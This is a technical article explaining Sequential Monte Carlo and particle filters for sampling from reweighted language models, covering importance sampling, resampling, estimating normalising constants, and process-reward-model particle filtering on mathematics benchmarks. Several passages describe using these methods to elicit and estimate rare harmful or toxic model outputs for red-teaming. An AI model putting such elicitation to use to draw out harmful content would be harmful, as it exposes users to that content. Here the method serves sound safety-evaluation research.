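# Sequential Monte Carlo and particle-based steering of language models at inference time

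## Sampling from a reweighted language model

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of algorithms for sampling from probability distributions that are too complicated to sample from directly. Statisticians developed it for problems such as tracking a moving object from noisy measurements that arrive one at a time. Researchers have recently applied it to language models. The algorithm generates many texts in parallel, scores them before they are finished, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. This changes the distribution of generated texts without changing the model's weights.

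A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Write p0 for the base model, the language model whose weights stay fixed. For a text s with tokens x1 to xT,

p0(s) = p0(x1) · p0(x2 | x1) · … · p0(xT | x1, …, xT−1).

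The text usually follows a prompt, which stays fixed and which the notation omits. Sampling from p0 takes little compute, because each token is drawn in turn, given the ones before it, until the text ends. Sampling under almost any condition other than a prompt is much harder. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) points out that even filling a gap between a given beginning and a given ending is intractable in general.

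### The target distribution

People often want something other than a typical text from p0. They may want text that obeys a rule, or text that scores well with a reward model (a second model that rates answers), or, if they study safety, examples of the model misbehaving. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat all of these as one problem, which is to sample from

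σ(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(s) φ(s), summed over every possible text.

Here φ is the potential, a non-negative score that is high for texts we want more of. σ is the target distribution, and Z is the normalising constant, the number that makes the target's probabilities add up to one.

For a rule, φ is 1 if the text obeys it and 0 if it doesn't. For a reward r, the usual choice is φ(s) = exp(r(s)/β). The resulting distribution, p0(s) exp(r(s)/β) after normalising, maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this known result. For a misbehaviour, φ can be a classifier's output on the finished text, either a probability or a yes/no answer at some threshold.

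Suppose the base model can produce only three texts, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the last two have the property we are looking for. Then Z = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the target gives the three texts probabilities 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The second text is still nine times as probable as the third, because the target only removes the texts without the property and rescales the rest. If the property is a kind of failure, a red-teamer who samples from the target sees failures in the same proportions as users would.

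The toy case also shows why Z matters in its own right. When φ is 1 for texts that meet a condition and 0 for all others, Z sums the base model's probabilities for the qualifying texts, so it is the probability that the base model produces one. When φ is graded, Z is the average value of φ over texts sampled from the base model.

The sum is trivial for three texts, but it has about 10^470 terms for texts of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of the problem. Computing the exact probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love" requires summing over all the possible texts that lead up to it.

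There is almost certainly no efficient way to compute Z exactly for general models. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula), even when the only condition is that the text ends at a given length. The proof uses a model that first writes out a random assignment of true and false to the formula's variables, then stops at once if the assignment satisfies the formula and one token later if it doesn't. The probability of stopping at the earlier point is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly would give the number of solutions. This is a worst-case result about exact computation, and it doesn't rule out estimating Z by sampling.

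### Drawing whole texts

The simplest methods let the base model, or some other model, finish its texts and only then look at φ.

Rejection sampling draws a text from p0 and keeps it with probability φ(s)/M, where M is at least as large as the highest potential any text can have. For a yes/no event, M is 1 and the procedure discards every text that fails the test. The kept texts are exact samples from σ, and the long-run share kept is Z/M. For a graded potential, a valid M may be hard to find, and setting it far too high means rejecting almost every text.

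Simple importance sampling keeps every text and gives each one a weight. It draws from a proposal q, which may be the base model or another distribution over texts, and computes the importance weight

w(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / q(s).

The average weight of the K texts is an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning that its expected value is Z. Picking one of the K texts with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate sample from σ, and the approximation improves as K grows.

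If q is the base model, the weight is φ(s), and for a yes/no event the estimate is the fraction of hits. A better proposal produces hits more often and gives each a smaller weight. Suppose an event has probability 10^-4, and the proposal raises every qualifying text's probability by the same factor, so that half its output qualifies. Each hit then has weight 2 × 10^-4, each miss has weight 0, and a few dozen texts give a decent estimate. The ideal proposal is σ, where every weight equals Z and one text would be enough, but nobody can sample from σ directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) uses altered copies of the model as proposals. Any such proposal must give nonzero probability to every qualifying text. If it never produces one kind of qualifying text, the estimate comes out too low, and the error can't be detected from the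 weights.

Best-of-N, the popular method, draws N texts from p0 and returns the one with the highest reward. In general, the returned text is not distributed according to σ. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two texts tie, best-of-N returns s with probability F(s)^N − F⁻(s)^N, where F(s) is the chance that a base-model text scores no higher than s, and F⁻(s) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula depends on the rewards only through how they rank the texts, so doubling all the rewards leaves best-of-N unchanged but makes a target built from exp(r/β) much more sharply peaked. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) expresses both distributions as multiples of the base model's density, with a factor of N·F(s)^(N−1) for best-of-N and a factor proportional to exp(βr(s)) for the target (β multiplies the reward there instead of dividing it).

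Reweighting by exp(r/β) cannot always reproduce best-of-n sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses a toy model with three outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns them about 32%, 50% and 19% of the time. No single β gives the same mix, because matching the ratio of the best output to the worst requires 1/β of about 2.7, while matching the ratio of the middle output to the worst requires about 12.

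To fix this, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes picking one of the N texts at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is simple importance sampling with the base model as proposal. The KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the constant can be large, and more texts are needed when the target is further from the base model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 with three texts when β is 1, but requires about 55,000 texts when β is 0.1.

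### What a rare event costs

If a yes/no event has probability p under the base model, n independent texts contain np hits on average, so one expected hit takes 1/p texts. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is only about 63% at n = 1/p and reaches 95% at about n = 3/p. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes far more texts, about 100/p, because the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits, so about a hundred hits are needed.

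| Probability of the event | Texts for one expected hit | Texts for a 95% chance of a hit | Texts for an estimate with about 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^-5 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 10^-7 | 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that an event of probability 10^-5 requires around a million texts. That would yield about ten occurrences and an error of roughly 30%, which is good enough for finding the order of magnitude. Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to get a small story-writing model to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. They found that rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of samples.

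*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. Suppose the proposal is the base model and the target is the base model conditioned on an event that has probability p. Each text that satisfies the event is then 1/p times as probable under the target as under the base model, so D is log(1/p) and about 1/p samples are needed. A proposal closer to the target would reduce D and therefore the number of samples.

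Rates this low matter because people use these models so much. Liu and colleagues cite a reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10^-6 per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Small tests miss such behaviour. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, first taking one answer per request with the most probable token at every step, then sampling 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when tested with single answers, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. If all 10,000 answers to a request are harmless, that rules out (at 95% confidence) only rates of harmful answers above about 3 in 10,000. Some of the harmful answers found may also be false positives, because an automatic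 judge decided what counted as harmful, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce about one false positive per request. In the notation above, φ is the judge's verdict, and Z is the rate at which it labels answers harmful.

### Finding, sampling and estimating

Finding one example of a rare behaviour, sampling faithfully from the forms it takes, and estimating its probability are different tasks. Rejection sampling can do all three given enough compute, but most methods that use less compute are good at some and poor at others.

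If the goal is to produce one example, any method that works is fine, including a search that ignores p0. The example proves that the behaviour is possible but provides almost no evidence about how often it occurs.

Sampling faithfully from the target is more demanding than searching for the single most probable text, because the samples have to appear in the right proportions. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a thorough search for the most probable way to continue "The Fed says", which returned the single word "no". That completion is very untypical of the model's output, with a probability of about 8 in a million. It is the most probable completion only because the model spreads the rest of its probability over an enormous number of longer sentences, each less likely than "no".

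An unbiased estimate of Z can still be far from the true value. If an event has probability 10^-5 and each run samples 10,000 texts, about nine runs in ten will find no examples and report zero. The others will report 10^-4 or more, at least ten times too much. The estimates average out to the true probability over many runs, but no single run gives a useful estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat this collapse to zero as a central problem of the field, although in their setting the randomness is in the prompt and the model always outputs its most probable token. They also note that an underestimate hides a real failure while an overestimate raises a false alarm, so the best estimator depends on which error matters more to the user.

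### Scores that come only at the end

The whole-text methods all waste computation by generating each text to its last token before evaluating φ, even when the opening words have already made success very unlikely.

A simple way to enforce the condition during generation is to forbid any token that would break it. Lew and colleagues tried this with the rule that no word may have more than five letters. Continuing "The Fed says", the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The rule allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but then blocked the tokens that would naturally complete it as "mortgage".

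Token-by-token filtering samples from the wrong distribution even when it never gets stuck. Suppose the base model opens with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that 1% of the texts beginning with A satisfy the condition, compared with 50% of those beginning with B. Both openings are legal, so filtering still chooses A 90% of the time. In the target distribution, A and B have relative weights of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so B should open about 85% of the texts.

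An exact left-to-right sampler multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the average potential of all the texts that could follow it, then normalises. Computing that average requires a sum over every possible continuation, which is as intractable as the sum for Z. Particle methods use rough estimates of the average to decide which unfinished texts to copy and which to drop.

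## How a particle sampler extends, weighs and resamples partial texts

The particle filter is the original version of SMC, used for tracking. Each particle is a guess about an aircraft's path so far, for example, and its weight depends on how well it fits the newest measurement. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, trace the method to three papers from 1992 and 1993, which built on importance sampling for sequences (1969) and resampling by importance weight (1987). The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, comes from one of the 1993 papers. The name "particle filter" seems to date from a 1996 paper by Pierre Del Moral, according to *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018).

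Del Moral's later work on Feynman-Kac formulae covers any random process whose paths get a non-negative score at every step. The scores don't have to come from measurements, so the same algorithm works on text. Lew and colleagues describe language generation this way, with a model appending tokens as the process and potentials on the text so far as the scores.

### One run of the sampler

Write sₜ for the first t tokens of a text. The sampler needs an intermediate target for each length t, which says how much it should favour each unfinished text of that length. Before normalising, this is usually

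γₜ(sₜ) = p0(sₜ) ψₜ(sₜ),

where ψₜ is a non-negative score for the unfinished text. Ideally the score would predict how well the text will turn out. A function trained to make this prediction is called a twist function. At the full length T, the score must be the potential φ, so that the last target is σ. Before the first token, γ is 1.

A run starts with N particles, each holding only the prompt, and goes as follows:

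1. Extend: for each particle, draw a next token xₜ from the proposal q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) and append it.
2. Weigh: compute each particle's incremental weight, wₜ = γₜ(sₜ) / (γₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁) · q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁)).
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to wₜ.
4. Repeat until the texts are complete. After the last token, skip the resampling and return the N texts with their weights.

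Picking one returned text with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate sample from σ, as in simple importance sampling. Because texts end at different lengths, Lew and colleagues leave a finished particle's text unchanged while the others keep growing.

Substituting the formula for γₜ splits the incremental weight into two factors:

wₜ = [p0(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁)] · [ψₜ(sₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁)].

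The factor on the right is the new score divided by the old one. If a new token raises a text's score from 0.2 to 0.4, the factor is 2. If the score stays at 0.8, the factor is 1, even if 0.8 is a high score. The text already got its extra copies when it reached 0.8.

Leaving out the division by the old score changes the target. The blog post *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* does this deliberately in a small demonstration, which runs a bootstrap filter on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. At every token, it weights each particle by exp(η · r), where r is a classifier's sadness score for the text so far and η sets the steering strength. The scores accumulate, so the target favours stories that are sad throughout over stories that only end sadly. Given the opening "When the prince came home, he saw", the unsteered model wrote about a bag of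 jewelry, and the steered model wrote about a sad family sitting by the stove.

The left-hand factor corrects for drawing tokens from something other than the base model. Lew and colleagues show that it can fix the token filter from the previous section, which got stuck at "mortg". If q is the filtered model, which draws only from the legal tokens, each particle's weight is the total probability that the base model gave to those tokens. After "mortg" that total is tiny, so the particle gets a tiny weight and will probably disappear at the next resampling. With these weights, the sampler targets the base model conditioned on the rule.

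### A three-token example

Suppose a model writes three tokens, each of which is A with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The target sequence AAA then has probability 0.001. If we sample twenty whole sequences independently, the probability that at least one is AAA is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 0.0198.

Suppose the sampler now has twenty particles. The proposal is the base model, and the score is 1 for a text of only A's and 0 for any other. A particle that draws an A gets weight 1, and the rest get weight 0. Resampling replaces the particles of weight 0 with copies of those of weight 1, so all twenty start the next step from an all-A text. The run succeeds if, at each of the three steps, at least one particle draws an A, which has probability (1 − 0.9^20)^3, or about 0.678. If no particle draws an A at some step, the run ends there and its estimate of Z is zero.

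Twenty whole sequences use at most 60 tokens, as do twenty particles. A 67.8% chance of a hit with whole sequences would require about 1,130 of them, or roughly 3,400 tokens.

The run also produces an estimate of Z, here the probability of AAA. Let m1 be the mean of the N incremental weights at step 1, m2 the mean at step 2, and so on. Zhao and colleagues give the estimate, for a sampler that resamples at every step, as

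Ẑ = m1 × m2 × … × mT.

If 2, 3 and 1 particles survive the three steps, the means are 2/20, 3/20 and 1/20, and the estimate is 0.00075. Implementations should follow the paper's equation rather than its pseudocode, because the last line of the pseudocode ends the product at T − 1 and so leaves out the final potential, apparently by mistake. In the example, the pseudocode would give 0.015, which estimates the probability that the text starts with AA (truly 0.01).

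The particle sampler's gain is smaller for estimation than for finding a single example. About 32% of runs give an estimate of zero, and the rest average about 0.0015, which offsets the zeros. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1.4 times the true value, compared with 7.1 times for twenty whole sequences. Matching the particle sampler's accuracy would take about 490 whole sequences, so the gain is a factor of about 24, compared with 57 for finding one example.

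These results depend on the score ψ. Suppose ψ is 1 for every unfinished text, and the sampler checks whether a text qualifies only after the third token. Then every weight at the first two steps is 1, and Ẑ is the fraction of finished texts that read AAA. The chance of a hit falls back to 0.0198 at best. If the sampler still resamples at those steps, using the independent draws in the recipe above, the chance drops slightly further, to about 0.0188, because it copies some texts and deletes others at random. AAA is an easy case because a partial text shows whether it is still on track.

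### Why poor scores don't bias the estimate

Zhao and colleagues state that Ẑ is unbiased whatever the intermediate targets are, as long as the last one is σ. This is surprising because a bad score can delete most of the promising texts.

The AAA example shows why it works. The forecast after each step is the estimate so far multiplied by the chance that a surviving text goes on to complete AAA. Before the first step, it is 1 × 0.001. In the run with 2, 3 and 1 survivors, it becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, then 0.015 × 0.1 = 0.0015, and ends at 0.00075. The number of survivors at each step averages two out of twenty, which matches the 0.1 chance of survival used in the previous forecast. So the forecast moves at random but has no tendency to go up or down, and its average at the end equals its starting value, Z.

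The general argument has the same shape. For a partial text sₜ, let hₜ(sₜ) be the sum of p0(s) φ(s) over every full text s that begins with sₜ, divided by γₜ(sₜ). The forecast is the product of the mean weights so far, times the weighted average of hₜ over the particles. When the sampler extends a particle, the expected value of wₜ · hₜ over the possible next tokens is

Σ q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁) · γₜ(sₜ) / (γₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁) · q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁)) · hₜ(sₜ) = hₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁).

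Both q and γₜ cancel, so neither the proposal nor the score affects the average. Resampling doesn't change the average either, because each particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. Since h equals Z at the start and 1 at the end, the expected value of Ẑ is Z.

Zhao and colleagues prove this another way, by treating the whole run, including every token drawn and every resampling choice, as one draw from a very large distribution. The importance weight of that draw is the product of the mean weights, so the result follows from the unbiasedness of simple importance sampling.

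A misleading score still makes individual runs unreliable. Suppose 10% of the particles start with A, and the score after one token is 1 for those and 10 for the rest. After resampling, only about 1% start with A. The weights at later steps divide the wrong score back out, so an A text that survives ends up with a large weight. The estimate is still right on average over many runs, but most runs produce no qualifying text and a few give estimates that are far too high. It is worse if ψ is zero for a partial text that could still have qualified, because the sampler deletes that text permanently, no later weight can compensate, and the estimate is too low on average.

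Although Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, programs usually compute log Ẑ to avoid numerical problems, and Naesseth and colleagues point out that its average is at or below log Z. A text picked from a single run is only an approximate sample from σ, but the approximation improves as N grows.

### When to resample

If the sampler never resamples, the product of each particle's incremental weights is the full importance weight of its text, and the method becomes simple importance sampling. Naesseth and colleagues note that its variance generally grows exponentially with sequence length. In practice, one particle soon holds almost all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy.

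One illustration uses ten particles on a sequence of real numbers and measures the average log of the unnormalised target density per step (higher is better). Without resampling, this average fell from −2.76 for sequences of 10 steps to −9.86 for 40 steps. With resampling, it fell only from −2.47 to −2.77.

Resampling adds noise of its own, however, because it replaces precise weights with whole numbers of copies. When the weights are nearly equal, it does more harm than good. Many samplers therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven, and they measure this with the effective sample size,

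ESS = 1 / (W1² + W2² + … + WN²),

where W1 to WN are the particles' weights after scaling them to add up to one. The ESS is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. With twenty particles, if one of them holds half the weight and the other nineteen share the rest equally, the ESS is 3.8. A common rule is to resample when it falls below N/2.

When the sampler skips a resampling step, it keeps each particle's weight and multiplies it by the next incremental weight. To estimate Z in this case, Zhao and colleagues multiply each particle's incremental weights over each stretch between resamplings, average these products over the particles, and multiply the averages from all the stretches together. *Graphical model inference* (2019) explains that the estimate stays unbiased because skipping a step is the same as resampling in a way that copies every particle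 exactly once.

In the AAA example, two survivors with equal weights give an ESS of 2, which triggers resampling under the rule. With the uninformative score, the ESS stays at 20 until the last token, so the sampler never resamples and keeps the full 0.0198 chance of a hit.

A high ESS can mean little. In that case it was 20 out of 20 even though the particles were no closer to the event than ordinary samples. Like the weights, the ESS can't be used to detect a kind of qualifying text that every particle has missed. It also returns to N immediately after resampling, even if the particles are N copies of a single text.

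### How to choose the copies

The recipe above uses multinomial resampling, which makes N independent draws. A particle with weight W gets NW copies on average, but the number varies a lot. With twenty particles, one with a weight of 0.1 gets two copies on average but none 12% of the time. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) identifies this loss of good particles as the main drawback of multinomial resampling.

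Systematic resampling avoids most of that loss. It lays the weights end to end along a line of length 1, picks one random point in the first stretch of length 1/N, and places the other points at intervals of 1/N after it. Each particle gets one copy for every point that lands in its segment, so its number of copies is always N times its weight, rounded up or down. The particle with weight 0.1 gets two copies every time.

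Two other schemes lie between these. Stratified resampling divides the line into N equal stretches and draws one point independently in each. Residual resampling first gives each particle as many copies as the whole-number part of NW, then draws the remaining copies at random. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016) prove in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* that neither scheme ever adds more variance than multinomial resampling.

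Douc and colleagues also show that no such guarantee holds for systematic resampling. Suppose the particles alternate between two values, x0, x1, x0, x1, and the x1 particles hold 75% of the total weight. The evenly spaced points land in the same positions within every x0, x1 pair, so x1 gets either half of the copies or all of them, each with probability one half. The average is the correct 75%, but every run misses it by 25 percentage points, however many particles there are. Shuffling the particles first removes the problem. They regard the example as a rare case and report that systematic resampling usually performs about as well as the other two schemes.

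### Resampling without replacement

Exact copies are more of a problem for text than for tracking. In tracking, two copies of an aircraft's position separate as soon as each gets its own random movement. But a language model frequently puts almost all its probability on one next token, so two copies of a partial text often draw the same token and remain identical, which wastes a particle.

To reduce this duplication, Lew and colleagues make K clones of each unfinished particle and extend every clone independently, which gives a pool of about KN weighted texts. They then cut the pool to N, keeping each member at most once, with a method close to one that Fearnhead and Clifford published in 2003.

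Suppose a pool holds six texts with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and three must survive. The method finds the number c for which the values of cW, capped at 1, add up to three, where W is a text's weight. Here c is 4. The heaviest text has cW = 2, so it is certain to survive and keeps its weight of 0.5. The others survive with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The method draws exactly two of them and gives each the weight 1/c, which is 0.25. A text with weight 0.05 has a 0.2 chance of surviving with weight 0.25, so its expected weight is unchanged and the estimate of Z stays unbiased. Two clones can still end up identical if they draw the same token.

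This resembles beam search, which also expands a set of partial texts and cuts it back, and Lew and colleagues say the two take about the same amount of computation. But beam search always keeps the highest-scoring texts, while resampling gives low-weight texts a chance to survive. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that generating several continuations of a block of tokens and keeping the best one does not sample from σ, even if the scores are perfect.

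### Shared ancestry

Resampling stops the weights from concentrating on one particle, but each time the sampler copies some particles and drops others, some lines of descent die out. After enough steps, all the particles descend from a single early one, which Naesseth and colleagues call path degeneracy. In their demonstration with five particles and six steps, all five final sequences have the same first element. With a language model, twenty finished texts could all have the same opening paragraph.

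Repeated resampling leaves all particles descended from a single ancestor, even when their weights are equal. If twenty particles go through multinomial resampling at every token, any two of them have the same parent with probability 1/20. The most recent common ancestor of two particles is therefore 20 tokens back on average, and that of all twenty is roughly 40 tokens back. Uneven weights shorten these distances. Naesseth and colleagues cite a bound proportional to N log N on the expected number of steps back to the common ancestor of N particles. The bound holds for the models used in tracking, under conditions that a language model with a long memory may not meet.

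The damage is greatest for questions about how texts begin. *Efficient particle-based online smoothing in general hidden Markov models* (2014) notes that, on long sequences, estimates about the early steps rest on practically a single draw. If a red-teamer runs the sampler once to see how harmful answers usually start and gets twenty answers with the same first sentence, they have learned about only one opening. The estimate of Z remains unbiased, but it may vary widely from run to run because it depends heavily on which openings survived.

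Resampling less often preserves more ancestors, but *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* warns that it increases the variance over time. Low-variance schemes such as systematic resampling help a little. Running the sampler several times independently is the surest way to get different openings. The estimates of Z from equal-sized runs can be averaged. Pooling the texts requires multiplying each text's normalised weight by its own run's Ẑ, so that a run that found little of the target counts for less.

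### Sharing computation between particles

Shared ancestry reduces the computation the sampler needs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes a set of internal vectors (keys and values) for each token it processes and reuses them for every later token. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it. If two particles begin with the same 300 tokens, their vectors for those tokens are identical, so the sampler needs to compute them only once.

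Lew and colleagues take advantage of this with a cache that all the particles share. It stores the texts as a tree in which each node is a token and each path from the root is a partial text. Each node holds the key and value vectors for its token and the model's scores for the next token. When a particle needs its next-token probabilities, the program follows the particle's text down the tree. If the whole text is already there, the program uses the stored scores without running the model. Otherwise it runs the model only on the missing tokens.

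In a successful run of the AAA example, all twenty particles hold the same text at the start of every step. The model therefore computes only three sets of next-token probabilities, for the empty text, A and AA, to supply all 60 draws. This saves less computation on real text, because the particles differ in their most recent tokens and each distinct text needs its own computation.

The same structure saves memory. *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) describes the typical family tree of a particle filter as a long trunk, shared by all the particles, with a small crown of branches at the end. A program can store the trunk once and delete the branches that have died out. According to *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025), storage for N particles over T steps then grows in proportion to T + N log N instead of T × N, under certain assumptions. If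 twenty texts of 1,000 tokens share their first 940 tokens, the program stores those 940 once and at most 1,200 more in the crown, compared with 20,000 if it stores every text separately.

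## Scoring partial texts with a reward model

In the AAA example, the first two tokens show whether a text is still on track. An unfinished solution to a mathematics problem is much harder to judge. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to do this. It takes a problem and the solution so far, and scores the reasoning steps, usually between 0 and 1. A particle sampler can use these scores as its ψ. Each particle then writes a whole reasoning step, instead of one token, before the sampler updates its weight. Scores that change the weights during generation, before the final potential is known, are called intermediate potentials.

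### Ratio and product

Write V(sₜ) for the PRM's score after t steps, and set V to 1 before the first step. The ratio rule multiplies a particle's weight by V(sₜ)/V(sₜ₋₁) at every step. Over three steps this gives

V(s₁)/1 × V(s₂)/V(s₁) × V(s₃)/V(s₂) = V(s₃).

Dividing each new score by the old one makes the earlier scores cancel, so the target is the base model's distribution times the final score. The product rule, which the sad-story demonstration used, skips this division, so its target is the base model's distribution times all the scores.

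Suppose the base model is equally likely to write two solutions. As each solution grows, the process reward model (PRM) scores the first 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the second 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Weighting at each step | First solution | Second solution | Second solution's share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of new score to old | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.648 | 76% |
| Exponential of the score | 6.05 | 13.46 | 69% |

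The rule should depend on what the scores mean. If V is the chance that the newest step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole chain is correct. If V is the chance that the final answer will be correct, the last score already reflects the earlier steps. The product rule then penalises the first solution just because its success was uncertain at the start.

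The rule also changes what Ẑ estimates. If these two solutions are the only possible ones, Z is 0.8 under the ratio rule, which is the average final score, and 0.424 under the product rule. If V is the chance of a correct final answer, the product rule's Z is not a forecast of accuracy.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the PRM as an estimate of the expected final reward, an interpretation that calls for the ratio rule. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise defines its target by a score on the complete solution. The two particle filters described below multiply in a new score at every step without dividing by the previous one.

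### Rollout Roulette

In *Rollout Roulette* (2025), Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues treat the PRM's score for each step as the probability that the step is accepted. Their target distribution is the base model p0 conditioned on every step being accepted, which is proportional to p0 times the product of the scores.

In each round, the language model adds one step to each of the N particles that is still unfinished, the PRM scores the new step, and the sampler resamples the whole set, whatever the effective sample size. Finished solutions stay in the set, where later rounds can still copy or drop them. When all the particles have finished, the program returns the solution that a reward model scores highest. Because this answer is the best of N particles and not a random draw, the benchmark results measure how well the method finds correct answers, not whether it samples from its target.

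Under the product rule, if finished solutions stay in the set, the sampler counts their final score again in every later round. If a finished solution scores 0.95 and an unfinished one keeps scoring 0.8, five more rounds multiply the finished one's relative weight by about 2.4. Under the ratio rule, a finished solution would have an incremental weight of 1.

The paper's resampling step doesn't quite match its target, because it draws particles with probabilities proportional to exp(w) instead of the weight w. Since w lies between 0 and 1, the best partial solution is at most 2.72 times as likely to be copied as the worst. The pseudocode also computes w from the current partial solution alone. Read literally, it therefore samples from p0 times the exponential of the sum of the scores, as in the last row of the table above.

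A PRM may return one number for each step of the partial solution, so the score can be computed in several ways. Puri and colleagues use the product of these numbers by default. They also tried the lowest number, the last number, and "model aggregation", in which the PRM scores the whole partial answer as one piece. On 100 problems, model aggregation improved most as the number of particles grew. If the sampler resamples on the running product at every step, as the pseudocode does, the default awkwardly lets the first step's score affect every round and the last step's score affect only one.

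Puri and colleagues also state a theorem that the weighted share of correct solutions in a run is an unbiased estimate of the target's accuracy. This can't be true in general. With one particle, the normalised weight is 1 whatever the PRM's scores, so the estimate averages to the base model's accuracy. With more particles, the estimate gets closer to the target's accuracy but is still biased at any finite N.

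### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments use small Qwen models as generators and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, as the PRM. The test problems come from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-level problems, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder ones from an American competition. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, generates one solution per problem, and every other method generates 32. The table gives the percentage correct on MATH500, then the number correct out of 30 on AIME.

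| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 54.4%, 1 | 70.0%, 3 | 79.6%, 5 |
| Majority vote | 61.0%, 2 | 79.6%, 6 | 84.0%, 4 |
| Best-of-N | 67.8%, 1 | 81.8%, 4 | 82.6%, 5 |
| Weighted best-of-N | 69.2%, 2 | 82.6%, 4 | 83.0%, 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2%, 5 | 83.0%, 4 | 86.9%, 7 |
| DVTS (parallel beam searches) | 76.6%, 4 | 82.8%, 5 | 84.6%, 6 |
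| Particle filter | 79.3%, 6 | 84.6%, 7 | 87.7%, 10 |

The particle filter scores highest in every column. It beats best-of-N by 11.5 points with the weakest generator. Its lead over beam search is smaller and shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.8 (four problems out of 500) as the generator gets stronger.

The abstract's claim of 4 to 16 times better scaling refers to the number of solutions each method needs to reach the same performance. DVTS needed 32 solutions with Llama-3.2-1B as generator, and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B, to match the particle filter with 8.

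The abstract also says that the 7B mathematics model reaches "o1 level accuracy". The results table compares it with OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, which scored 87.0% on MATH500 and solved 12 AIME problems. The particle filter matched o1-preview on MATH500 but solved two fewer AIME problems.

The method also scored highest on two tests outside mathematics, using Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and the same mathematical PRM. It got 70.3% on questions about financial documents, compared with 68.7% for majority voting, and 84.2% on chemistry questions, compared with 80.9% for best-of-N.

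### When an early score is wrong

Puri and colleagues designed their method to fix early pruning, where a search drops a good solution because the process reward model (PRM) scored its opening too low. They show a case in which the PRM scored the first step of a correct solution lower than the first step of a wrong one. A beam search that kept only the higher-scoring opening would have permanently lost the correct solution.

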